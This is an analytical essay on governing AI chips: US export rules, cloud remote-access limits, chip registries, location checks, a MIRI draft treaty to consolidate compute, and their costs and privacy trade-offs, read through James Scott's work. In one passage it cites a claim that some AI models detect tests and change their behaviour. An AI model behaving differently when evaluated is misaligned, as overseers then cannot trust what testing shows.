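The licence conditions also affect how companies sell the chips. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026), the new policy covers only exports from the United States. The exporter must have a third party test the chips in the United States, have safeguards covering customers' identity and remote access, and certify that American customers have enough supply. A chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer therefore has to travel to the United States first.

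The A800, H800 and H20 are strong evidence that chipmakers design to a limit, but Nvidia did this only for one market and kept making faster chips for everyone else. It changed the chips because a licence depended on their specifications. A registry that only recorded each chip's TPP would have given it no reason to make the H20, although officials could later attach duties to the entries. American politicians have also encouraged companies to sell chips below the limit. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quotes President Trump as saying, on the day BIS announced its cloud rule, "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing."

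### What the November 2026 rule may change

The cloud rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so most of its effects can only be predicted so far, but one came early. On 12 November, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres before a rule arrived, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

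The earlier controls had probably already affected where companies housed chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Southeast Asian data centres have increasingly rented computing power to Chinese customers since October 2022. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Cheap land and power also drew data centres to the region.

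The November rule will probably have less effect on the size of data centres than its threshold suggests. It counts only the computing power that restricted companies rent, so an operator with 50,000 H100s could still rent 700 of them to a Chinese company. The rule is more likely to lead to many rentals just under the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating computing power for restricted customers from the rest. Operators who follow this advice may build halls with separate networks for Chinese customers.

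The rule may also influence which chips they install there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes that the limit allows as many H200s as H100s, because the two have nearly the same TPP. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and reads it over 40 per cent faster. Restricted customers could run larger models within the same limit by renting H200s, so operators will probably favour that chip.

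The effect on company structure depends on the test of where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, which BIS already applied to chip sales, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). A Beijing company therefore can't get around the test by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. It would have to move its headquarters or put itself under a foreign parent, and some companies will probably try.

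Scott describes a similar response to a Russian land reform before the First World War. Officials wanted each family to exchange its scattered strips of land for a single farm, but some peasants registered a "paper consolidation" and went on farming their strips. A company that registered a new parent in Singapore but kept its managers and engineers in Shenzhen would be doing much the same. The ownership checks in the November rule should catch some of these companies, but a company can also genuinely move to a new parent.

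In the five countries where only recipients with an American parent company are exempt from the licence requirement, local operators have a reason to become American-owned and may look for American buyers or partners.

BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would also have limited whole countries, giving most of them a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*. A country could have doubled its quota through an agreement with the US government. Companies planning very large sites might then have chosen countries for their unused quota instead of their cheap electricity, but BIS never enforced the rule, so this effect can't be checked.

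### Gathering chips into declared sites

Some researchers want governments to decide where chips are housed. The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI. They believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such AI. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

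The treaty would measure chips in H100-equivalents and apply to any set with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s, if the chips were in the same place or had fast links between them. Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and gather them into declared sites, where inspectors would monitor them. Its register would give the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they were connected, and would have to be updated at least every 90 days. Any transfer would require 14 days' notice to the treaty's technical body and that body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the body certified its destruction.

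Scher and colleagues chose 16 by weighing what that many chips could do against how hard smaller groups would be to find. They calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, the size at which their treaty would ban a training run. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. The researchers expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

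Two eight-chip servers can hold the largest openly available models without exceeding the draft treaty's 16-chip limit. If governments adopted this limit, many buyers would probably stop at 16 chips, as English householders stopped at nine windows under the window tax. The draft forbids countries to break up clusters to avoid the limit, and Scher and colleagues say the treaty body might have to lower it to eight.

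The treaty would also require any plant that inspectors could not track to stop making AI chips, and it would let the coalition's governing council cap the number made each year.

#### Is this like resettlement?

The resemblance to Tanzania is strongest in the choice of sites. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, much as Tanzanian officials preferred villages beside a main road. Countries could not spread chips over so many sites that monitoring became infeasible, and would have to consolidate them further on request. They would also try to keep AI chips apart from ordinary computers, because mixing the two might make inspection harder. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consolidated chips are easier to watch and, if a country breaks the treaty, easier to disable. Their deadline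 of 120 days is much shorter than the fourteen months Nyerere allowed in 1970 for resettling the population of the Dodoma region.

But Tanzanian farmers lost their homes and could no longer use what they knew about particular soils, water sources and seasons, whereas a chip does the same calculation in any building with enough power and cooling. Scher and colleagues would leave large data centres, which hold most of the computing power, where they are and in private ownership. They would move only some of the smaller clusters, and the owners could keep using them over a network, as cloud customers already do. They suggest that the US government could take chips by paying compensation, as the Constitution requires when it takes private property.

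The comparison is therefore weak for chips but better for some of their users. A university laboratory with 24 H100s would be over the limit. If inspectors moved its machines to a distant data centre, researchers could still run their programs remotely but could no longer rewire the machines, and might have to send sensitive data off site. Scher and colleagues do not consider remote access an onerous restriction, which is reasonable for most users but less so for people who study the hardware itself.

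The need to gather chips may also be temporary. Scher and colleagues estimate that developing hardware that could reliably report a chip's use would take two to five years, and think that fitting it to existing chips could take one or two more. Inspectors could then monitor chips wherever they were. Scher and Thiergart noted earlier that export controls can concentrate computing power in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to agree to inspections. This is a milder approach that does not require moving chips between buildings.

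### Do fixed duties favour large providers?

Some duties cost about the same whatever the size of the company. Suppose lawyers, record-keeping and customer checks cost a cloud provider $500,000 a year. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, a provider that rented out 1,000 H100s all year would earn about $17.5 million and spend 2.9 per cent of it on these duties. A provider with 100,000 H100s would spend 0.03 per cent.

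Evidence from banking supports this reasoning. A 2016 article by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis drew on a survey of small American banks. It found that compliance made up about 8.7 per cent of non-interest costs at banks with less than $100 million in assets, and about 2.9 per cent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. The banks reported these figures themselves and had an interest in lighter rules, but the difference is large.

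The European Union's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018, shows how the effects of regulation can change over time. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Both changes had mostly disappeared by the end of the year, but they persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

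Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic (2023) used data on employees' occupations to estimate the share of their wage bills that firms across American industry spent on complying with regulations. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones, perhaps because many rules exempt small firms. Mid-sized neoclouds might be in a similar position, since they are big enough to reach a threshold but may be too small to have a department of export lawyers.

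A threshold can protect the smallest chip holders. The yearly allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule would have covered a buyer of about 1,700 H100s (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The November rule similarly exempts operators that provide little computing power to restricted companies. But in the five countries with the stricter licence requirement, the exemption for companies with American parents favours the large American cloud companies over local rivals of any size. The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on the market.

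People who learn the paperwork early can also gain from it. Scott writes that in French-ruled Vietnam, clerks and interpreters who understood the new land titles occasionally became landlords of whole villages, whose farmers had thought they were clearing free common land. Large cloud providers already have staff who know the export rules, and could offer chips to customers whose smaller suppliers had failed to get a licence.

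Officials may not object if the market becomes more concentrated, because a few large companies are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones. Scott quotes the economist Jeffrey Sachs on Soviet-style planners, who had "no desire to coordinate the activities of hundreds or thousands of small firms" if one large firm could do the job.

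## What does the visibility cost, and who pays?

Official estimates of what governments would spend on these schemes are low, partly because companies would do most of the work. Estimates of the companies' costs are harder to find. Industry groups have objected to the Chip Security Act mainly on grounds of feasibility and trust, and appear not to have published their own cost estimate.

### Money and paperwork

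CBO expects the Chip Security Act to cost $12 million, which would pay for ten BIS employees at an average of $240,000 a year each. This figure excludes what exporters would spend on audits, software or sworn statements. CBO must report the cost of any new duty that a bill imposes on private firms, but licence conditions do not count as duties because nobody has a right to an export licence. CBO does count the requirement that companies without a licence give the Commerce Department information when it asks. It expects this to cost less than $214 million a year, which is the legal threshold for a large burden, not an estimate of the cost. CBO also expects BIS to refuse more licences, so some exporters would lose sales.

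The amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would require the Commerce Department to analyse the cost of each security mechanism and recommend a cost-effective set. Congress would therefore vote on the amendment before seeing that analysis.

DataBreachToday reports that the Commerce Department expected its January 2024 proposal on foreign customers to cost up to 1,837 cloud providers and resellers as much as $170 million a year in total. They would have had to set up a programme for identifying customers, keep it up to date and certify it annually. The average is about $93,000 each, or roughly half a per cent of the annual revenue of a provider that rents out 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour each. A small reseller would pay a larger share of its revenue.

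That proposal appears never to have become a final rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since required customer checks abroad. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. The rule is 132 pages long, according to National Law Review, and takes time to read.

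American agencies must estimate how long the public will spend on each form, and BIS's estimates are mostly small. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks OK to Keep Tracking Export Shenanigans* (2026), a summary of a government notice, gives 2,224,151 respondents and 97,456 hours for one set of export records, or less than three minutes each. In a Federal Register rule, BIS estimates 3 minutes for an electronic export filing and 15 hours for a request to be removed from a trade blacklist. These figures are plausible for routine filings, but an exporter who has to find out who owns a data centre's customers could spend days on a single sale.

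#### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

One company has challenged an official estimate of this kind in court. In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, ordered 82 cryptocurrency mining companies to report their electricity use every month. Miners run large numbers of specialised computers in buildings much like data centres. The EIA estimated that they used between 0.6 and 2.3 per cent of the country's electricity, and it needed better information to narrow that range.

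An agency must normally invite public comments before it starts a survey, first for 60 days and then for another 30. The EIA used an emergency procedure to skip this step, citing a rise in the price of bitcoin and the strain of winter weather on the power grid. Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued on 22 February. A federal judge in Texas blocked the survey the next day, and about a week later the EIA agreed to drop it, destroy the answers it had received and begin again with the ordinary procedure.

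The EIA estimated that each report would take 30 minutes. Riot told the court that its staff had already spent more than 40 hours, over 80 times as long. Riot had reason to give a high figure, and the first report usually takes longest. But even if later reports took a tenth of the time, each would still take more than eight times the official estimate.

The judge objected to the lack of an emergency, not to the government asking for the information. BIS can issue export rules without taking comments first, as it did in November 2026, but the law on paperwork still applies to the forms that go with them. If BIS rushed out a survey of chip holders, it could lose months in the same way.

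#### Canada's gun registry

Building a registry can cost far more than planned, as Canada found with firearms. In 1995 its Parliament passed a law requiring people to register rifles and shotguns as well as handguns. The Department of Justice said that the firearms programme, which also licensed owners, would cost C$119 million and bring in C$117 million in fees, leaving taxpayers to pay C$2 million. In December 2002 the Auditor General reported that the department now expected to spend more than C$1 billion by 2005 and to collect about C$140 million. Her 2006 follow-up report put the net cost to March 2005 at C$946 million.

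The department had meant to focus on the few high-risk owners. By its own later account, it ended up regulating every owner heavily through a complex process that was expensive to run. Several provinces refused to administer the programme, the government cut fees to persuade people to register, and programmers had to keep changing the computer system as the rules changed.

Canada's gun registry was cheap to run once it existed. The national police estimated in 2010 that ending the registration of long guns would save no more than about C$4 million a year. Police officers queried the database thousands of times a day, though their computers made many of those queries automatically. Parliament abolished long-gun registration in 2012 and the government destroyed the records, so Canada lost most of what it had paid for.

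A chip registry would avoid some of these costs, because manufacturers already give chips serial numbers and a few companies hold most of the chips. The Canadian programme cost roughly C$135 for each of about 7 million registered guns. That adds a lot to the price of a hunting rifle, but it is less than half a per cent of the price of an H100, which cost about $31,000 in 2025. However, two causes of the Canadian programme's costs could easily recur. BIS has changed its limits on chips repeatedly since 2022, and each change could require new software and new entries. Foreign governments could also refuse to take part, as the provinces did.

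### Who would read the reports?

BIS received $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million in 2025. That budget covers all the goods it controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts. It is less than half the value of the servers that allegedly reached China over a few weeks in the Super Micro case. In fiscal year 2023 BIS handled about 38,000 licence applications and made about 1,500 checks on foreign buyers. In 2025 CNAS reported that one BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

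Suppose BIS wanted to visit 1,000 foreign data centres twice a year and check a random sample of 300 chips each time. If an inspector needed two minutes to find each chip and read its number, one visit would take 10 hours, and all 2,000 visits would take 20,000 hours. An employee works about 1,800 hours a year, so the checks would occupy about 11 people, not counting travel or report writing. The ten new employees in CBO's estimate could not do it, even if they did nothing else.

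Exporters could instead pay outside auditors, and timing servers could check chips automatically, so that BIS inspectors visited only sites where something looked wrong. But auditors paid by exporters may not look very hard, and someone would still have to investigate the false alarms. If even 1 per cent of a million exported chips failed a check each month, BIS would have 10,000 cases a month to explain, although one faulty network might cause hundreds of them.

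BIS could hire more people if the industry paid. A $10 charge on each of a million exported chips would raise $10 million a year, about four times the yearly cost of the ten new employees. It would add about 0.03 per cent to the price of an H100. Congress would probably have to authorise the charge, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge for processing licence applications.

### What the records reveal

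A rival can learn a good deal about a company's plans from a list of its chips. If an AI developer with 50,000 chips registers another 100,000, the rival can guess that the developer will soon train a larger model. Records of use are more revealing, since a sudden increase in rented hours may come just before a product launch, and a drug company that starts renting chips may be opening a new line of research.

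Sastry and colleagues include threats to personal privacy and leaks of strategic and commercial information among the risks of governing compute. The privacy risk is greatest if the rules reach small users, because a record of what someone computes at home can be as intimate as a record of what they read. This is one reason they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

In its September 2024 proposal, BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it, according to the copy on Justia, a legal information website. The reports would have covered much more than chips, including who possessed a model's files, how the developer protected them, and what safety tests had found. After each company's first notice, BIS would have sent detailed questions and allowed 30 days for the answers. Even a company that no longer met the criteria would have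 had to confirm for seven more quarters that nothing had changed.

The Defense Production Act would have kept the answers confidential. An agency may not publish what it collects under that act unless the president finds that secrecy harms the national defence, and an official who leaks it commits a crime. These protections deter officials from publishing the information, but they don't prevent anyone from stealing it.

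Under the November 2026 rule, sensitive information also goes to other companies. Exporters must obtain and keep records of a data centre's customer checks, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A cloud provider may have to share information about its customers with a chip supplier that also sells to its competitors. An independent auditor could check the customers' names and tell the supplier only that none had owners in a restricted country. It is unclear whether BIS would accept this, since exporters must be able to show it the details.

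### Designs that reveal less

Officials could collect less data. The timing method already gives only a rough location, and the server could withhold the exact reply time and report only "near enough" or "not confirmed". Whoever runs the server would still see when each chip was online, and might notice if an operator shut down half a site.

Publishing only totals also helps keep each company's chip count confidential, but less so where a few companies own most of the chips. If a country has two operators and the government publishes their combined total, each can subtract its own chips and learn how many the other has. Statistical agencies commonly withhold a total when only one or two companies contribute to it. If governments did the same for chips, many countries would have nothing to publish.

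A threshold protects individuals better. Under the 16-H100 limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, almost no private person would have to register. But 16 chips are enough to run a large published model, which creates the gap discussed earlier.

Cryptography could let officials check a record without reading all of it. An operator with 100,000 chips could write an entry for each, add a random number so that nobody could guess the entry, and compute its fingerprint, a short code that changes completely if the entry changes. The operator would then combine the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprint each pair, repeating this until one was left. That would take 17 rounds, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The authority would receive only the last fingerprint. To verify a chip for an inspector, the operator would show its entry and the 17 other fingerprints needed to recompute the last one.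 If the result matched, the entry was in the original list. Sampling 300 chips would reveal only their 300 entries, and the operator could not rewrite the list before the inspector arrived.

A similar method could hide each company's holdings in the reconciliation sum, which compares registered chips with factory output. In a scheme that the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991, a company with *x* chips picks a secret random number *r* and publishes

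C = gˣ × hʳ

Here *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers, and the arithmetic uses only remainders after division by a very large prime number. Nobody can work out *x* from C. But when three companies' values are multiplied, the exponents add up:

C₁ × C₂ × C₃ = g^(x₁+x₂+x₃) × h^(r₁+r₂+r₃)

If the companies jointly compute and reveal the two sums, anyone can confirm that the total is right without learning what each company holds. Each company must also prove that its *x* is not negative. Otherwise, two companies could cheat by having one use a negative *x* to cancel the other's chips in the total.

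Neither method prevents a company from recording a false number, so inspectors would still have to look at chips. Hidden records are also harder to investigate. An official who can see the names may notice that ten small companies with the same director have each bought 200 chips, but will miss this if the register shows only totals. The methods are therefore better suited to a treaty, in which governments want to check an agreed number without exposing their companies, than to finding smugglers.

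### Stolen records and stolen keys

If a complete chip register were stolen, a hostile state could use it to choose which buildings to attack or spy on, and a smuggler could use it to find small companies with chips worth buying or stealing.

The Commerce Department, which would hold an American register, has already lost information to hackers. In 2023 attackers whom Microsoft linked to China forged logins with one of the company's signing keys, the secret numbers its servers use to prove that a login is genuine. They read email, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's, at 22 organisations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the attackers had got the key.

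Location checks also depend on keys. Each chip has its own, which the manufacturer usually signs with a master key so that a server can check that the key belongs to a real chip. A thief with one chip's key could impersonate only that chip, but a thief with the master key could invent any number of chips that the server would accept. The manufacturer would then have to certify every genuine chip again.

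In 2022 hackers stole about a terabyte of Nvidia's data, including two expired certificates the company had used to sign software, and criminals soon used them to sign malicious programs. Companies normally guard chip keys more carefully than software-signing certificates.

The manufacturer could split the master key among several custodians so that none could sign alone. Governments could similarly divide the register into national lists instead of keeping one world list. But the reconciliation sum works best when someone can see all the lists together, so officials would have to accept a weaker check or use sealed totals like those above.

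### Trust abroad

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under BIS's limits. About two weeks earlier, Washington had agreed to let sales resume. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking features. It also said American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature.

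Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors", or hidden ways to access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then published an article called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that any such feature would be a gift to hackers, and cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s, a telephone encryption chip for which the US government would have held copies of the keys. Researchers found a flaw in it, and few people bought it. Reber did not object to software that owners choose to install, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

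Chinese officials had grouped together location checks, kill switches and backdoors, which do different things. A location check does not let the server read a chip's data or switch the chip off. A kill switch would switch it off, and a backdoor might allow almost anything. But a buyer cannot easily confirm that a chip or its software only checks location. Nvidia partly addressed this in December 2025, when it said it planned to publish the code of the Fleet Intelligence program that customers install.

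Sales of the H20 had stopped in April 2025, when Washington began to require a licence, and they barely restarted after the summons. In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work, and Nvidia soon asked some suppliers to stop production. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. Its finance chief blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

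Nvidia, which opposes tracking, can fairly say that the prospect of it gave Beijing a reason to discourage purchases, although Congress had not passed any tracking law. But Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and the Financial Times reported that officials resented a remark by the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The newspaper also reported that the regulator told large companies in September 2025 to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. This suggests that Beijing would eventually have restricted the H20 even without the dispute over tracking.

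Chinese companies themselves showed little sign of fearing Nvidia's chips. They kept buying smuggled ones, and in November 2026 they were trying to secure more Nvidia chips in overseas data centres before BIS's cloud rule arrived.

Customers elsewhere can switch from American chips only if another supplier has enough to sell them. FDD Action (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for the Chip Security Act, quotes the former US official Chris McGuire, who says that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If Huawei made 300,000 chips in 2025, as Bloomberg's figures imply, they would have had the power of about 60,000 of the best American ones. Buyers can link more of the weaker chips together, as Huawei does in its large machines, but this takes much more electricity. Chinese companies would also want most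 of the supply. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 Huawei chips, but her ministry soon withdrew the statement.

The claim that tracking drives customers to Chinese chips is therefore weak for the next year or two. It is stronger for the longer term, because a government planning data centres for the 2030s may prefer less powerful chips from a supplier that cannot be ordered to track it. Covert tracking could damage trust more than a published check would. On 13 August 2025, two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers they suspected were heading for China.

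### Does verification allow more exports?

Supporters of location checks argue that they would let the United States export more chips, because BIS could approve sales that it now refuses for fear of diversion. The new policy on chips for China lends this some support. BIS used to presume it would refuse applications to export chips such as the H200. Since January 2026 it has considered them, on conditions that include customer checks and independent testing. The rule in the Federal Register also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States.

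These checks probably did not cause the change, because President Trump had announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales in return for a quarter of the revenue. Location checks would also matter less for legal sales to China than for sales elsewhere, because an H200 sold legally to a company in Shanghai is allowed to be there, and American officials worry mostly about how the company will use it.

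The argument fits Malaysia better, since BIS's stated concern there is diversion. But so far BIS has given more weight to ownership than to verification. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor needs a licence even if all its chips respond to a timing server every day, while an American-owned one next door does not. Holland & Knight reports similar treatment elsewhere. Companies in the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless BIS has already approved everyone involved in the deal. Chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot obtain the "authorized" status that would let foreign factories ship their most advanced chips without a licence, so those that BIS has not individually approved face immediate disruption.

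A Malaysian operator that installs the software bears the expense and loses some privacy, but still has to apply for the same licence as a neighbour that has installed nothing. BIS could change this by loosening its controls for countries with verified chips, which Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department recommend.

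## Does Scott's warning apply to chips?

A Malaysian data centre can make its chips fully legible to American officials and gain nothing from it. Scott would hardly have been surprised, because his book is full of people whom officials counted and mapped and left worse off. His warning, put as an argument, has four steps:

1. Registries, customer checks and location checks reduce what they record to a few standard facts.
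2. The facts they leave out matter.
3. Officials act on the record as if nothing were missing.
4. People come to harm as a result.

### From the record to the harm

All three schemes simplify, but a label loses less information when the things it covers are more alike. Scott gives the example of Mende women in Sierra Leone, who found improved swamp rice much less palatable as leftovers than the harder upland kind. A family that grew swamp rice might have to cook more often in the busy season, when cooking could take three or four hours a day. A table of yields shows none of this. An official who knows that a chip is an H100 knows nearly everything about it as it left the factory, because Nvidia has every H100 made to the same design.

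The information missing from chip records is mostly about people, such as what a customer is computing and why. Those details matter little to an export officer but a great deal to an official looking for dangerous models. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that oversight works only if overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee. He contrasts a program that American courts use to predict reoffending with recent AI models. The program did about as well as untrained volunteers, and a court could judge it by ordering its maker to disclose the method. Disclosure would not be enough for the models, some of which detect tests and change their behaviour. Rost's assessments are one person's judgement, and he offers the patterns he finds as hypotheses. On his scale, chips are easy to oversee, since an inspector can count them and test their keys.

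Customer checks lose more detail than chip counts do, because companies differ from one another more than chips do. For example, the category "ultimate parent in China" covers a hospital group, a toy maker and a military laboratory.

Officials sometimes look past the record. BIS put a hold on shipments to the buyer in the Super Micro case even though the seller's and buyer's documents agreed. But an official may know what a category leaves out and still have to follow it because, as Scott says of land maps, the state gives its categories the force of law. Under BIS's cloud rule, an official may know that a year-long rental just below the limit allows far more computation than a one-day rental just above it, but can't treat the year-long rental as the larger one.

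The harm would also differ from that in Scott's cases, where peasants lost food, grazing and homes. A cloud company without a licence loses business and its customer loses computing time, but both can recover if BIS reverses its decision. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on AI, however, losing chips might hurt people who had never rented one, much as the end of common land hurt families who were not in the register.

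### Scott's four conditions

Scott doesn't think legibility causes catastrophes by itself. In his summary, legibility gives a state the capacity to remake society, high modernism gives it the desire, authoritarian power gives it the determination, and a weak civil society offers little resistance.

A world treaty would involve far more administrative ordering than export controls do. American rules govern who may buy or rent chips abroad and leave companies to decide what to compute. The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted would cover all but the smallest clusters in the world and let a council cap production.

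High-modernist belief is harder to find. BIS wants to keep a product from a rival, and it has rewritten its limits several times as chipmakers designed around them, which doesn't suggest faith in a master plan. Scher and colleagues fear scientific progress in AI more than they trust it. But they share with Scott's planners the assumption that a central body can track a technology worldwide and stop it from advancing.

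AI companies may fit Scott's description of high modernism better than their regulators do. In *High Modernism made our world* (Programmable Mutter), the political scientist Henry Farrell treats twentieth-century state planning and Facebook's attempt to connect the world through algorithms as two forms of the same faith. The comparison extends easily to developers who promise that AI will remake the economy.

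The United States is willing to coerce. It arrested a founder of Super Micro, and the Commerce Department can block or allow exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. But Scott's condition requires an authoritarian state, and American officials answer to courts and elections. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to put in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules.

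An operator in Johor has less protection, because US officials, whom Malaysians did not elect, write the rules on which chips it can buy. Scott mentions late colonial rule as a setting in which planners could override popular opposition. The comparison is limited because Malaysia is a sovereign state that can pass its own laws and bargain with Washington.

American society is also strong enough to resist, at least where large companies are concerned. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes how Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, that removed the Gain AI Act from the 2025 defence bill. The act would have let American companies buy AI chips before anyone could send them to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million fighting it. A small cloud company in Thailand lacks the means to mount a similar campaign.

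Resistance can also fail quickly. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that the White House's alliance with Nvidia and other technology companies helped stall earlier efforts. Trade groups said again in November 2026 that tracking would cede markets to Chinese competitors, but within weeks congressional leaders cleared three chip bills for the package.

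Scott observes that wars, revolutions and depressions favour authoritarian planning, because governments take emergency powers and the public becomes readier to accept a new order. This matters most for the treaty, because Scher and Thiergart based their estimates on political will like that in the United States after 11 September 2001. If governments agree to a strict treaty, they will probably do so after a disaster or a severe scare, when they are readiest to use force and citizens are least able to object. Export controls fall well short of the conditions Scott thinks a catastrophe requires. A treaty made in an emergency would come closer, though it would still lack a utopian plan.

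### Why the warning may not carry over

Chips are already standardised before officials record them, unlike a village's customs, so a registry has less variation to erase. Scott also accepts that legibility helps with tasks such as vaccination and relief for the poor.

The economist Brad DeLong accepts Scott's attack on central planning but not how he generalises from it. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One’s Intellectual Roots*, asks why Scott's book opens with the failure of German forestry rather than with English farmers, who a century or so earlier had used systematic experiments to learn which crop rotations gave the best lasting yields. The objection is strong because a collection of failures can show how schemes go wrong but not how often.

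DeLong also complains that Scott repeats the economist Friedrich Hayek without giving him enough credit. Hayek argued that useful knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot, so a central planner can never gather it. He called it "a somewhat comic fiction" that a planner could have a complete inventory of the materials and tools in even a single plant. A chip registry lists just one kind of product, whereas Hayek was objecting to planners who would use their inventory to decide what everyone should make.

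Hayek's argument is therefore weak against counting chips but stronger against allocating them, which BIS has begun to do. A January 2026 BIS rule caps shipments of the H200 and similar chips to China at half of each chip's American sales, and no official knows whether that share is at all related to what buyers in either country could do with the chips.

Scott says his conclusions apply to standardisation by markets as much as by states. DeLong calls this "at best undemonstrated". He finds mētis, or practical knowledge, throughout the modern company, in a cashier's flick of the wrist at a barcode scanner or a lecturer's sense that the audience is lost. He adds that people gladly gave up some old skills, and Scott concedes this about lighting fires with flint once matches were cheap. A registry would also make some practical knowledge less valuable, such as a reseller's knowledge of who has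 spare H100s, but the public would hardly miss it.

In a reply to Scott for Cato Unbound (2010), DeLong argued that a state that cannot see its society cannot help curb "roving bandits or local notables", though he granted that one that can see it cannot protect people from its own fits of terror. In the chip trade, smugglers most obviously correspond to the bandits, and Nvidia, whose records officials depend on, corresponds to the notables.

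#### Does better information improve public services?

Political scientists and economists have tested whether legible societies are better served. In *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (2017), Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang measured legibility using the ages people reported in national censuses. Where officials keep no good records of births, many people round their age, so too many reported ages end in 0 or 5. If 20 per cent of ages end in 0, 20 per cent end in 5 and 7.5 per cent end in each of the other eight digits, one person in five would have to report a different last digit to make the digits evenly spread. Lee and Zhang found that countries with more accurate ages tended to collect more tax and provide more public goods. Wealth may explain part of the link, since rich countries have both better schools and better records.

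Experiments give firmer evidence about cause. *Building State Capacity* (2016), by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, reports an experiment run with the government of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The government introduced identity cards linked to fingerprints for people who received public wages and pensions, in a random order across 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people. In the subdistricts that got the cards early, workers received their wages faster, and households in the public employment scheme earned about 24 per cent more from it. Government spending on the scheme did not rise, so the extra money must have come from what officials and middlemen had been taking.

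The same economists got a different result in Jharkhand, another Indian state. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020) reports a randomised trial covering 15 million people who received subsidised grain. Requiring a fingerprint check did not reduce theft, and people who had not already linked an identity number to their ration card received about 10 per cent less. The government then used the new transaction records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and cut deliveries to match. This sharply reduced both theft and the amount of grain that families received.

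The Jharkhand calculation resembles the reconciliation sum for chips. Dealers whose stock existed only on paper no longer had the grain to hand out, and their customers bore part of the shortfall. A licensing authority could make the same mistake by cutting off a cloud company because its records didn't balance, since customers who had done nothing wrong would also lose their computing time.

### When seeing prepares control

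Scott compares the modern state to a beekeeper. To harvest honey from a straw hive, people usually drove off the bees and often destroyed the colony. The modern hive keeps the honey apart from the brood, in neat vertical frames, so a beekeeper can inspect the colony, weigh the honey, and leave the bees enough to survive the winter. The bees are better off, but they now depend on how much the beekeeper decides to take.

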